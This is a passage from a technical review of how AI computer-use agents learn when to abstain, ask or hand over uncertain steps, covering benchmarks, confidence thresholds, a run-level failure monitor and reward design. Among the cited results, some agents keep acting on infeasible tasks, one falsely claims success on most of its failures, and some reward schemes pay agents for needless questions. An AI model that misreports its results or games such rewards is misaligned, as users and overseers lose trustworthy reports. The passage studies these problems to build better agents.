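A quit rate that high is acceptable only because Bonagiri and colleagues used tasks with deliberate gaps and a simulator designed to make mistakes likely. The tasks include few routine requests that would reveal needless quitting. GPT-5 quit on only 12% of tasks and still had the second-highest safety score under the stronger prompt, at 2.11, so a model can be safe without quitting often.

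Many of the tasks were also possible once the user supplied a detail. In one example, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two. Under the weaker prompt, the agent notices the ambiguity but sends the money to the first address anyway. Under the stronger prompt, it quits and asks the user to confirm the address. An agent that can ask questions could ask for the right address and then continue the task. Bonagiri and colleagues accept that quitting is a coarse response and propose training agents to choose between asking, requesting permission and stopping.

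### When a necessary tool is missing

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created tasks that remain impossible even if the agent asks the user for help. Their agents call software tools directly instead of using a screen. The researchers had three models attempt ordinary tasks, recorded which tools appeared in every successful attempt, and removed those tools to make the tasks infeasible. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that 94.7% of a sample of 283 were infeasible. Among the rest, the most common fault was that another tool could do the same job.

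Nine models had instructions to check feasibility first and reply STOP if a required tool was missing, but they continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of the infeasible tasks, averaged over four datasets. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most feasible tasks, 59.6%, but continued on 54.6% of the infeasible ones, so doing well on feasible tasks did not ensure that a model recognized impossible ones. Continuing used 2.3 to 5 times as much text as stopping early. These agents had a complete list of their tools from the start, whereas a computer-use agent often has to search the interface to learn what it can do.

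Splitting the work between a planner and an executor made agents less likely to continue with infeasible tasks. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of these tasks by itself, but on 2.6% when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B executed. Cheng, Cai and colleagues suggest that planning exposes missing tools before any work begins. However, they tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the pair would still attempt feasible ones.

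Single agents also received a joint score, the share of all tasks on which the agent either stopped correctly or completed a feasible task. GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 61.2%. Joint scores depend on the mix of tasks. On the hardest dataset, 107 of the 272 tasks were infeasible, so an agent that always stopped would score 39.3%, more than the 37.1% scored by the best of the nine models. Reporting results on feasible and infeasible tasks separately avoids rewarding an agent that always stops.

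### Few agents have been trained to abstain

All of these gains came from prompts, steering or the division of work between models. Few published studies train a computer-use agent specifically to recognize impossible tasks. The clearest case is a comparison in the ConflictGUI study, where Huang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,600 feasible instructions and 800 conflicts of each type.

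| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuned | ConflictGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible instructions | 74.2% | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| Internal conflicts | 9.6% | 88.9% | 69.0% |
| Conflicts with the screen | 13.2% | 48.6% | 71.2% |
| Infeasible requests from another benchmark | 19.2% | 52.3% | 73.2% |
| Long tasks with a late conflict | 2% | 2% | 36% |

Fine-tuning worked best on internal conflicts, which an agent can detect from the words alone, and it reduced performance on feasible instructions no more than ConflictGuard did. However, the 88.9% may be too high because ConflictGUI has only 300 conflicts of each type outside its test set. Unless Huang and colleagues created new ones, some of the 800 training examples also appeared in the test set.

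The fourth row uses 73.2% for ConflictGuard, which is the paper's result for the 8B model. The paper's comparison of the two methods gives 86.2%, but that matches its result for the 32B model. Using the 8B result makes the comparison fair and the advantage smaller.

The last row is the most relevant to computer use. Fine-tuning on single screens brought no improvement on tasks where the conflict appeared only after several steps. Those examples gave the model no practice at pursuing a reasonable plan and then abandoning it when the evidence changed. Training on complete runs could provide that practice if some runs end in a justified abstention after a search and others find the control in the last menu. Reinforcement learning could also provide it, but only if abstaining is rewarded. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that a search agent never rewarded for answering "unknown" abstained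 in under 1% of its attempts at unanswerable questions.

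## Handing over a step when confidence is low

An agent that is unsure about one step can hand that step to a helper, such as the user or a stronger model, and then continue the task. The agent can score each action and hand over any step that scores below a threshold, which applies Chow's rule to each step separately.

### How OS-Kairos learns its scores

In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a phone agent of this kind from an existing model, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B. In a pilot test on 350 difficult tasks, that model chose the right type of action on 98% of steps but completed only 17% of the tasks. The paper calls the model's tendency to carry on regardless "over-execution".

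To produce the scores, they collected 1,000 instructions for about a dozen apps, chosen to cause trouble. In some cases the agent lacks the skill, in others the user's permission or a necessary detail. The agent then worked through the instructions on real phones while a stronger model, GPT-4o, supervised each step:

1. GPT-4o, which has already divided the instruction into a list of steps, works out from the screenshot which one the agent has reached.
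2. The agent proposes an action, and GPT-4o proposes its own.
3. GPT-4o compares the two and scores the agent's action from 1 (it definitely cannot achieve the goal) to 5 (it definitely will).
4. If the score is 5, the program carries out the agent's action. Otherwise it carries out GPT-4o's.

The last step lets the researchers score the agent on screens it would never have reached alone, because GPT-4o corrects its earlier mistakes.

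The scores largely measure agreement with GPT-4o. The scoring prompt treats GPT-4o's action as an example worth 5 points and limits the agent to 3 if it chose a different type of action. This method detects wrong button presses well, but is less good at detecting when the agent lacks information or permission. If a user hasn't said how sweet they want their coffee, the agent and GPT-4o may both pick the first option and agree. A click that correctly grants an app access to the user's location can also score 5, although only the user can give that permission. The researchers checked and refined the runs afterwards, which may have removed some of these cases.

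They then fine-tuned the agent to write an action followed by its score in a single output. At run time, the agent hands over any step that scores below a threshold. The default threshold is 4, so it hands over steps that score 1, 2 or 3. At a threshold of 1 the agent never hands over, and at any threshold above 5 it hands over every step.

### How much the helper contributes

Cheng, Wu and colleagues trained on 800 of their recorded runs and tested on the other 200. They also trained and tested on AITZ and Meta-GUI, two existing collections of phone tasks. Whenever OS-Kairos hands over a step in these tests, the testing program supplies the recorded correct action, so every handover counts as a success. The table gives the share of correct steps.

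| Dataset | Original agent | Original agent, fine-tuned on the dataset | OS-Kairos with help | Gain over original agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 61.4% | 84.8% | 95.9% | 34.5 points |
| AITZ | 33.7% | 58.3% | 87.5% | 53.9 points |
| Meta-GUI | 23.6% | 84.3% | 96.4% | 72.8 points |

On its own test set, OS-Kairos got every step right in 88.2% of tasks, compared with 55.9% for the fine-tuned agent, 14.3% for the original agent, and 39.1% for GPT-4o working alone.

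The paper gives no handover rate, but a minimum can be calculated from its last column. Cheng, Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to asking for help "without changing the model capabilities". If so, the agent must have handed over every additional correct step, which amounts to at least 35% of steps on the paper's own test set, 54% on AITZ and 73% on Meta-GUI. If training also improved the agent's own actions, the true rates could be lower.

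A second estimate for their own test set comes from the accuracy of the decisions to hand over. These were right on 86.87% of steps overall, with separate figures of 70.75% for intervention and 96.44% for autonomy. If the separate figures are the shares of handovers and of solo steps that were justified, the handover rate x satisfies

0.7075x + 0.9644(1 − x) = 0.8687

This gives x = 37%, meaning the agent handed over 37% of steps and needed help on 29%. The paper's definitions also allow the reverse, with 29% of steps handed over and help needed on 37%. A task has about five steps, so in either case the helper stepped in about 1.5 to 2 times per task.

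Choosing which steps to hand over by confidence score works better than choosing them at random. Handing a random 29% to 37% of steps to a perfect helper would raise the original agent from 61% to between 72% and 76%, and the fine-tuned one from 85% to about 90%. OS-Kairos, which chooses by score, reached 96%.

A test of 50 instructions on real phones gives a better idea of the helper's contribution, because the helper could fail.

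| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original agent alone | 26% |
| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos, helped by GPT-4o | 32% |
| OS-Kairos, helped by a person | 70% |

With GPT-4o as its helper, OS-Kairos completed three more tasks than the original agent and two fewer than GPT-4o alone. Replacing GPT-4o with a person added 19 tasks with the same agent, so most of the gain in the last row depends on having a competent person available. The test did not include a person helping at random steps, so it cannot show how many of those tasks depended on asking for help at the right steps.

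### Moving the threshold

When Cheng, Wu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 5, both step and task success increased. With a helper who is always right, success would increase even if the confidence scores were poor, because handing over more steps can only add correct ones. A developer choosing a threshold also needs to know how many handovers each setting causes.

*Act2Intention* (2026) reports both quantities for a different kind of phone agent, which uses the user's recent actions to predict what they want. The agent acts on its prediction only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

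| Threshold | Cases acted on | Success when acting | Successes per 100 cases | Failures per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.7% | 22.7 | 77.3 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 29.4% | 11.8 | 28.2 |
| 0.80 | 14% | 34.6% | 4.8 | 9.2 |

A threshold of 0.60 prevents 49 failures and gives up 11 successes. But the agent would have succeeded in 18% of the cases where it held back, compared with 29% of those where it acted, so the score only weakly separates good predictions from bad ones, and the threshold mostly makes the agent act less.

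### What kind of help the agent needs

A score of 2 from OS-Kairos could mean that the agent can't find a button or that it doesn't know what the user prefers. *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) presents RecAgent, a phone agent that treats these separately. Perceptual uncertainty arises when a crowded screen keeps the agent from finding the right element, such as the search box in a music app. Decision uncertainty arises when the task is ambiguous or depends on a preference, such as the sweetness of a coffee.

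RecAgent handles perceptual uncertainty without involving the user. It ranks the elements on the screen by their relevance to the current subgoal and keeps only the best matches, for example the top ten. If an action on one of these elements doesn't work, the agent goes back, excludes that element and tries another.

For decision uncertainty, a component called the Interaction Agent examines the subgoal, the last action and the resulting screen. It returns a yes or no on whether the agent needs the user and, if yes, a question to ask. It doesn't return a numerical score, so developers have no threshold to adjust.

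The Interaction Agent makes this check after each successful action. This timing suits the coffee order, where the sweetness options may appear only after the agent opens the drink's page. But if the action sends a payment, the check comes too late, and the agent cannot go back to undo it. Hao and colleagues report 47.8% success on AndroidWorld, compared with 47.4% for the next-best agent using GPT-4o, but that result is for the whole system and doesn't show whether its questions helped.

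### An alarm for the whole run

Some failures only show up over many steps, such as when an agent keeps returning to the same dialog. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the run so far instead of a single action. Its monitor works from outside the agent, using the agent's screenshots, written reasoning and actions.

The monitored agent, built on Qwen3.7-Plus, fully solved 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks. It ended 64 of its 71 failures by claiming success and never used its action for declaring failure. This is partly because its instructions reserve that action for unrecoverable errors and tell the agent not to question an earlier feasibility check. In four tasks that the check had wrongly judged feasible, the agent wrote that the task was infeasible and then deferred to the check.

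At each step, CURA combines six signals into a risk score S. They include phrases such as "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning, the amount of text it produces, and how much the next screen differs from what successful runs would predict. The monitor then updates a running total:

W = max(0, previous W + S − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when the total W reaches a threshold. One strange step rarely triggers the alarm, because W shrinks again if the following steps look normal, but repeated strange steps add up.

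Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs only. They choose a limit on the share of successful tasks that trigger a false alarm, and the method guarantees with 95% confidence that the actual share stays within it. The guarantee assumes that future successful tasks come from the same distribution as the runs used to set the threshold. The method does not guarantee that the monitor will catch failures.

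| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

These rates are per task, so they do not build up over a long task as MEGA-GUI's per-step false refusals do. The monitor raised 19 false alarms and 30 justified ones at the 10% limit, and 46 false alarms and 43 justified ones at the 20% limit. On successful runs held out from both fitting and calibration, the false-alarm rate at the 10% limit averaged 5.6%.

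The researchers used the 20% setting to decide when to call in Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that could correct the agent or make it plan again. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks, the alarm went off in 38, and the agent solved 23 of the 70. The agent also solved 23 when it instead received a plan from Claude Opus 5 at the start of every task. About 13 successes in each group could be luck, since a second attempt sometimes works without help. As with OS-Kairos, there was no comparison in which the stronger model stepped in at random moments.

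Needless help also did some harm. When the researchers reran the 46 solved tasks that had triggered false alarms, the agent solved 38 of them. Two of the eight losses happened without any intervention, so chance explains some of the drop. Counting both gains and losses, the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305. In a version with the threshold tuned to give 10% false alarms, ending a run at the alarm instead of calling for help would have reduced the success rate by 8 points.

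CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several apps, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught only 22% of failures in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. Those runs ended quickly and looked normal. In one document task, the agent carefully carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about formatting, and nothing in its behavior revealed the error.

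### Software the agent has never used

An agent makes more mistakes in unfamiliar software, so it needs the most help there. But the developer used familiar apps both to train the agent to score its confidence and to choose the threshold below which it hands over a step.

Neither OS-Kairos nor CURA was tested on apps left out of training and calibration. Cheng, Wu and colleagues split their runs at random, so the same apps can appear in training and testing. They did test whether training on one dataset transfers to others. After training on Meta-GUI, the agent completed 83.9% of the tasks in their own test set, close to the 88.2% it completed after training on their own data. It also completed 29.1% of AITZ tasks, more than the 24.5% completed by the version trained on AITZ.

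The helper was again always right in these tests, so an agent that hands over more often gets better results. The original agent failed on most Meta-GUI steps, so the training data probably contained many low confidence scores. In one published Meta-GUI example, OS-Kairos asked for help at nearly every step. The good transfer results could therefore come from frequent handovers rather than from confidence scores that remain accurate.

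CURA provides more direct evidence that a threshold may not transfer. When Kumar and colleagues applied the monitor unchanged to runs planned by a stronger model in the same apps, the false-alarm rate tripled. Even with the original planner, the false-alarm rate under an overall limit of 10% varied by app, from zero in the image editor to 10.8% on tasks involving several apps.

On a new app, the more serious risk is that the agent hands over too rarely. The invented figures below show how often an agent with OS-Kairos's five scores is right in 100 steps on familiar apps and 100 on a new one.

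| Score | Familiar apps: steps | Familiar apps: right | New app: steps | New app: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 98% | 60 | 85% |
| 4 | 15 | 92% | 20 | 65% |
| 3 | 8 | 70% | 10 | 50% |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | 30% | 10 | 20% |

Suppose, as before, that a mistake wastes 20 minutes, a handover takes 1 minute, and the helper is right 95% of the time. The agent should then act alone only if its chance of being right exceeds 90%. On familiar apps, a threshold of 4 implements this rule exactly. The agent hands over 15 steps and makes an average of 2.6 mistakes on the others.

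On the new app, the same threshold produces 20 handovers and 16 mistakes. A developer who monitors only the handover rate would see it rise from 15% to 20% but miss the sixfold rise in mistakes. The expected loss is 20 × 2 + 16 × 20 = 360 minutes. Handing over every step would lose less, 200 minutes, because even a step with a score of 5 now has only an 85% chance of being right.

That comparison assumes the helper knows the app. If the user is right only half the time, as in the earlier icon example, the cut-off falls to 45%, and the agent should hand over only steps scoring 1 or 2.

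One response is to detect unfamiliar inputs separately. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether an agent's confidence in its output could identify them. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs also accepted 85% of unfamiliar ones on phones and 94% on computers and the web. The paper's own method measures how far an input lies from the center of the training data in the model's internal representation. It learns which distances are typical and treats inputs at any other distance as unfamiliar.

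GEM distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs with 90% to 100% accuracy on eight datasets, and asking a cloud model for help with the unfamiliar ones raised step success by 9.4%. But the tests compared whole datasets, which may also differ in screen format or the wording of instructions, so detecting a new app on the same phone could be harder. Unfamiliar inputs also aren't necessarily difficult. Wu, Cheng and colleagues observed that agents tended to succeed more often on inputs farther from the center.

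Another response is to calibrate the confidence score. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to give its confidence along with each click, while *SafeGround* (2026) samples several clicks and sets a threshold that limits the error rate among the clicks it accepts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 ways to estimate uncertainty. The best methods for one model usually remained good on other datasets, but rankings from open models were almost no help in predicting which methods worked for closed commercial ones. Calibration can also fail when the test data differ from the calibration data, so a developer moving to a new app needs results from that app.

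Checking a small number of steps can reveal that the agent's scores are very unreliable. If the agent were right only 85% of the time when it gave a score of 5, a person who checked 20 such steps would have about a 4% chance of finding no mistakes. A developer could therefore start with a strict threshold in each new app and relax it once a person has checked enough steps. This takes more of the user's time at first, but it doesn't rely on the agent detecting that its scores have become unreliable.

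### A score or an ASK action

A developer can change OS-Kairos's threshold without retraining the model. The threshold can be higher for a step that deletes files than for one that opens a menu, and a user who dislikes interruptions can lower it. The ASK action that Wu and colleagues trained into VeriOS-Agent has no such setting in normal use. How often the agent asks depends mainly on its training examples. If users find that it asks too often, the developer can change the prompt, with uncertain results, or retrain the model. A developer with access to the model's internal probabilities could also treat the probability of ASK as a score and set a threshold on it.

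Unlike a confidence score, the ASK action gives the user a specific question to answer. With only a low score, the user knows that the agent may be wrong but still has to examine the screen and work out the problem. Answering "What level of sweetness do you prefer?" is quicker than taking over a page of coffee options. A high score is also no substitute for the user's permission.

A confidence score can decide when to involve the user, and the model can then write a question or explain why it wants to hand over. The score would need updating whenever the agent changed. OS-Kairos learned from GPT-4o's ratings of one agent, and after further training that agent might no longer make the mistakes those ratings reflect.

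## What different rewards teach an agent about asking

Reinforcement learning keeps scoring the agent's own attempts as the agent improves, unlike OS-Kairos, which bases its confidence scores on fixed ratings. What the agent learns about asking depends on the rewards the developer sets for a correct result, a wrong result, a question and an abstention.

Suppose the agent has to delete the third photo in an album of six. Without asking, it picks the right photo with probability p = 0.7. If it asks which end to count from and the user answers, the probability rises to p′ = 0.95. The attempt ends when the agent deletes a photo or abstains.

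### Rewarding success alone

The simplest reward is 1 for deleting the right photo and 0 for anything else. If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore never does worse than abstaining, even when p is 0.01.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this argument about language models in general. They call grading binary if every response scores 1 or 0 and "I don't know" always scores 0. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. They class nine of ten popular benchmarks as binary, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, restates the argument.

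This reward encourages questions only if someone answers them. If a simulated user replies, asking earns 0.95 and guessing earns 0.7. If no one replies, or a program sends a fixed message telling the agent to continue, p′ stays at 0.7 and asking never increases the reward. Asking lowers the reward if there is also a step limit or a penalty for long attempts. Training without replies therefore gives the agent no reason to ask, even if a user will be available later.

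### Penalizing mistakes

Now suppose a wrong deletion earns −k and abstaining earns 0. Acting alone earns an average of

p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only when p > k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so at p = 0.7 the agent does better by abstaining. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 0.9.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes this reward under the name Reinforced Hesitation and sets a higher penalty in fields where errors matter more. Its example penalties are 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 99%.

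*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the version with k = 1 on models that answer factual questions. It used GRPO and gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It also trained the same models with a binary reward that gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, the binary reward scores them equally and the model learns nothing from that group, whereas the three-valued reward gives the abstention a positive advantage.

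These are the results for Llama3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model also received search results:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-valued reward lowered correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. The model therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

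The TruthRL model also abstained more selectively than a model trained with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples of replying "I don't know" to questions it failed to answer in repeated attempts. On grade-school math problems, which neither model had seen in this training, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3%, while the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a, answering pays when p exceeds (1 + a)/2.

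| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays when p exceeds | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But their score, correct answers minus wrong ones, also counts abstentions as 0, so it favors the model trained on the same values. If each abstention counted as half a correct answer, the model in the last row would score 51.6 and the one in the middle row 49.2. The experiment gives a good reason to match the reward to what users value, but it doesn't show that abstentions should always earn 0.

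### Charging for questions

A penalty for mistakes makes questions more valuable. Asking before acting has an expected reward of p′ − k(1 − p′), which is (1 + k)(p′ − p) more than acting without asking. In the photo task, the answer adds 0.25 to the expected reward when k = 0 and 1.0 when k = 3.

To discourage needless questions, a developer can subtract c for each one. With no penalty for mistakes, asking pays when p′ − p exceeds c. If the answer would raise the agent's chance of success to 0.95, the thresholds are:

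| Cost per question | The agent asks when p is below | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | It asks at every doubt the user could reduce |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | It asks when an answer would help noticeably |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | It is nearly silent |

If the penalty for asking is 0.4, an agent choosing between two equally likely photos still asks, though asking raises its expected reward by only 0.05. If the user's answers were less reliable and raised its chance of choosing correctly to only 0.8, it would guess.

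With a penalty c for each question and a penalty k for each error, asking beats acting alone when p′ − p exceeds c/(1 + k). A question penalty of 0.4 almost silences the agent when k = 0, but when k = 3 it deters questions only as much as a penalty of 0.1 would at k = 0. A developer who raises the error penalty to prevent wrong deletions will therefore also get more questions, unless the question penalty rises with it.

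The photo task, with p = 0.7, has a different best choice under different rewards:

| Reward | Act alone | Ask, then act | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only, user answers | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 | Ask |
| Success only, nobody answers | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | Act; asking adds nothing |
| Question costs 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 | Ask |
| Question costs 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 | Act |
| k = 3, nobody answers | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | Abstain |
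| k = 3, question costs 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | Ask |

An agent trained with a high penalty and no simulated user learns to give up on tasks it could complete after asking one question.

### What the agent has to know about p

None of these rewards gives the agent the value of p. If only success is rewarded, the agent doesn't need to know p, because acting is always at least as good as abstaining. With a penalty for mistakes, it needs to recognize whether p is above or below k/(1 + k). With a penalty for each question, it needs to estimate p′ − p, which also requires judging how much the user's answer would help.

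The agent learns these distinctions from the kinds of screen where its attempts fail, but this works less well for errors that resemble successes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers don't always come from random guessing and that a confident answer can be false. An agent that always mistakes a certain archive icon for a bin will lose reward if the icon appears in training, but it has no reason to hesitate if it first encounters the icon afterwards.

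The value of p also changes during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a small Qwen model that was right on 70.1% of the grade-school math problems it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward when the penalty is 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. The researchers then trained the model with a penalty 25% higher, which should have made abstaining the better choice.

The model kept answering when the penalty was 25% above the break-even value. At that penalty, answering earns more reward than abstaining when accuracy is above about 0.75, and the model's accuracy rose past that level within 40 training steps. Some of the rise could have come from abstaining on hard problems, but accuracy also rose from 0.71 to 0.79 in one run with a much lower penalty, where the model hardly abstained. With a penalty four times the break-even value, answering required an accuracy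 of 0.90, and the two runs reached only 0.80 and 0.77. The exact penalty at which the model stops answering is uncertain because there was only one run at the 25% higher penalty.

A developer who sets k from the agent's initial success rate may therefore see less abstention than expected because the agent has improved. In one variant, Wei and colleagues used fixed labels instead. They sampled 256 answers to each question before training and rewarded abstaining if all were wrong. This lowered the CRAG score from 37.2 to 32.7, probably, they suggest, because the labels did not follow the model's changing knowledge.

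### Bonuses that pay for needless questions

If an agent asks too rarely, rewarding it for every question can teach it to ask pointless ones. Suppose success earns 1 and each question earns a bonus of 0.2. An agent that asks six pointless questions and deletes the wrong photo gets 1.2, while one that deletes the right photo without asking gets 1. Any bonus larger than the penalty for a question means that asking raises the agent's expected reward even when p′ = p. Limiting the bonus to one question per task helps, but the agent still gains by asking once on every task.

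Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a more careful bonus in AgentAsk, a small model that checks messages passing between cooperating AI agents. It can send one of them a question before a message goes any further. It has no human user and no screen, but its reward has the same weakness. For each message, the effect term is

- +1 if AgentAsk asks and no further clarification is necessary
- −1 if it asks and further clarification is necessary
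- 0 if it doesn't ask

The reward gives +1 for a question that leaves nothing to clarify, which is meant to encourage questions that settle a problem. But if the message was already clear, a needless question also meets that condition and earns +1, while correctly staying silent earns 0.

Three other terms could correct this. The frequency penalty is

−λ × max(recent questions − 1, 0)

where λ sets its strength. It discourages a series of questions but doesn't charge for the first. The format bonus depends on whether the output has the required form, so it doesn't distinguish needed from needless questions. The final score rewards a correct result for the whole task and falls only if the question spoils that result. On a clear message in a task that would succeed anyway, a first needless question therefore still earns more than silence.

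Other parts of the training limit the exploit. The objective includes a budget for delay and computation, and a term that penalizes drift from the model Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned on examples, including messages labeled as needing no question.

In practice, AgentAsk did not ask constantly. With a Qwen model, it added between 3.3% and 9.7% to the cost of the three systems for which Lin and colleagues give detailed figures. They also removed reward terms one at a time. These results are for programming tasks in a system called MasRouter, with the delay of the original system set to 100:

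| Reward | Accuracy | Delay | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 83.6% | 103 | 7.7% |
| Without the frequency penalty | 81.3% | 118 | 9.6% |
| Without the effect term | 80.1% | 108 | 7.0% |
| Final score only | 79.7% | 123 | 13.2% |

The effect term improved accuracy, and removing the frequency penalty increased delay and cost, but neither delay nor cost measures how many questions were unnecessary. Lin and colleagues also report the share of clarifications that resolved an error without a follow-up. That measure has the same flaw as the effect term, because a question about a clear message needs no follow-up either.

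A better bonus would reward only questions that fill a known gap. The deletion method in Navi-plus makes this possible, because the developer knows which detail is missing from each instruction. If the delivery method is missing, a question about it could earn the bonus, and a question about anything else would incur the penalty. Alternatively, the developer could run the task with and without the answer and reward the agent for the difference in success. The developer then doesn't need to know which detail is missing, but this approach requires more attempts, and chance can make a useless question appear helpful.

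### Stating the penalty in the instruction

A fixed k commits the agent to one threshold, though the same user may accept much less risk when deleting family photos than when sorting screenshots. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instruction and telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake earns −t/(1 − t).

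Substituting this penalty into the earlier threshold gives p > t, so the threshold equals the target t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the target so that one model can adapt to any level of caution. If the penalty is hidden, developers can reasonably disagree about how cautious a model should be, and no single model will be best at every level. They also want established benchmarks to adopt targets, because a separate test of honesty has little influence if the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

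The first attempt to train a model this way failed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Kalai and colleagues' wording with a random target for each question. The model's refusal and error rates hardly changed with the target.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure largely to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A group of two attempts, one that acts and one that abstains, is enough to show the effect. If the action succeeds, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1 for acting and −1 for abstaining. If it fails, the rewards are −k and 0, and the advantages are −1 for acting and +1 for abstaining. The average advantage of acting is

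p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The penalty has disappeared. Training favors acting whenever p exceeds 0.5, whether k is 1 or 100.

Larger groups have the same problem if they contain only two different rewards. The size of the penalty matters only when correct answers, mistakes and abstentions all occur in the same group. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

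Their method, RLEC, still subtracts the group's mean reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, a few mistakes can dominate training, because the penalty reaches 99 at a target t of 0.99. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ. This leaves the best decision unchanged, because every reward for a question is multiplied by the same positive number. RLEC raises b from 0 to 1 during training, so the penalties are strong early on and more stable later.

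For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the model again behaved almost identically at different targets.

The model learned to respond to the stated target but did not always meet it. It reached 81% accuracy when asked for 90%. On a set of difficult factual questions, of which it could answer only about 5% correctly, it was still badly overconfident, and its accuracy was an average of 38 percentage points below the target.

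### Trying a question in the first place

A well-designed reward has no effect on a question that the agent never tries. If an agent asks in a share a of its attempts at a task, the chance that a group of G attempts contains no question is

(1 − a)ᴳ

For groups of eight:

| Share of attempts with a question | Groups with no question |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 6% |

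If all eight attempts guess, training reinforces the lucky guesses. A higher reward for asking doesn't help, because no attempt receives it.

The agent's first questions may also be bad ones. It might ask about a detail already on the screen, or ask the right question and then ignore the reply. Suppose only a share u of its questions lead to the full improvement from p to p′, and the rest change nothing. Asking then pays only when

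u × (p′ − p) > c

In the photo task, with p′ − p = 0.25 and c = 0.1, asking raises the expected reward only if more than 40% of the questions work. An agent below that level learns to stop asking, even though it would benefit from asking well.

Starting with fine-tuning on examples addresses both problems. It makes questions common enough to appear in most groups and teaches the agent to word them and use the replies. The agent needs separate practice at using replies, which the answer samples in VeriOS provide. Lin and colleagues begin training AgentAsk this way, with examples that record whether to ask, which agent to ask and what to say.

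The order of later training matters too. In the TruthRL experiments, the binary reward quickly reduced abstentions almost to zero. An agent trained first for task success may likewise stop asking questions, and a reward added later for good questions would then have little to reinforce. Developers can avoid this by including tasks with missing information, and a simulated user who can supply it, from the start.

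### From wrong answers to wrong steps

The experiments with TruthRL, RLEC and AgentAsk used text, and most scored a single final answer. The basic incentives also apply to a computer-use agent, but how much a mistake matters can differ, because an agent can sometimes repair a wrong step.

Suppose the agent notices and undoes a wrong deletion with probability r, losing d for the extra work, and otherwise receives −k. A wrong step is then worth

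w = r(1 − d) − (1 − r)k

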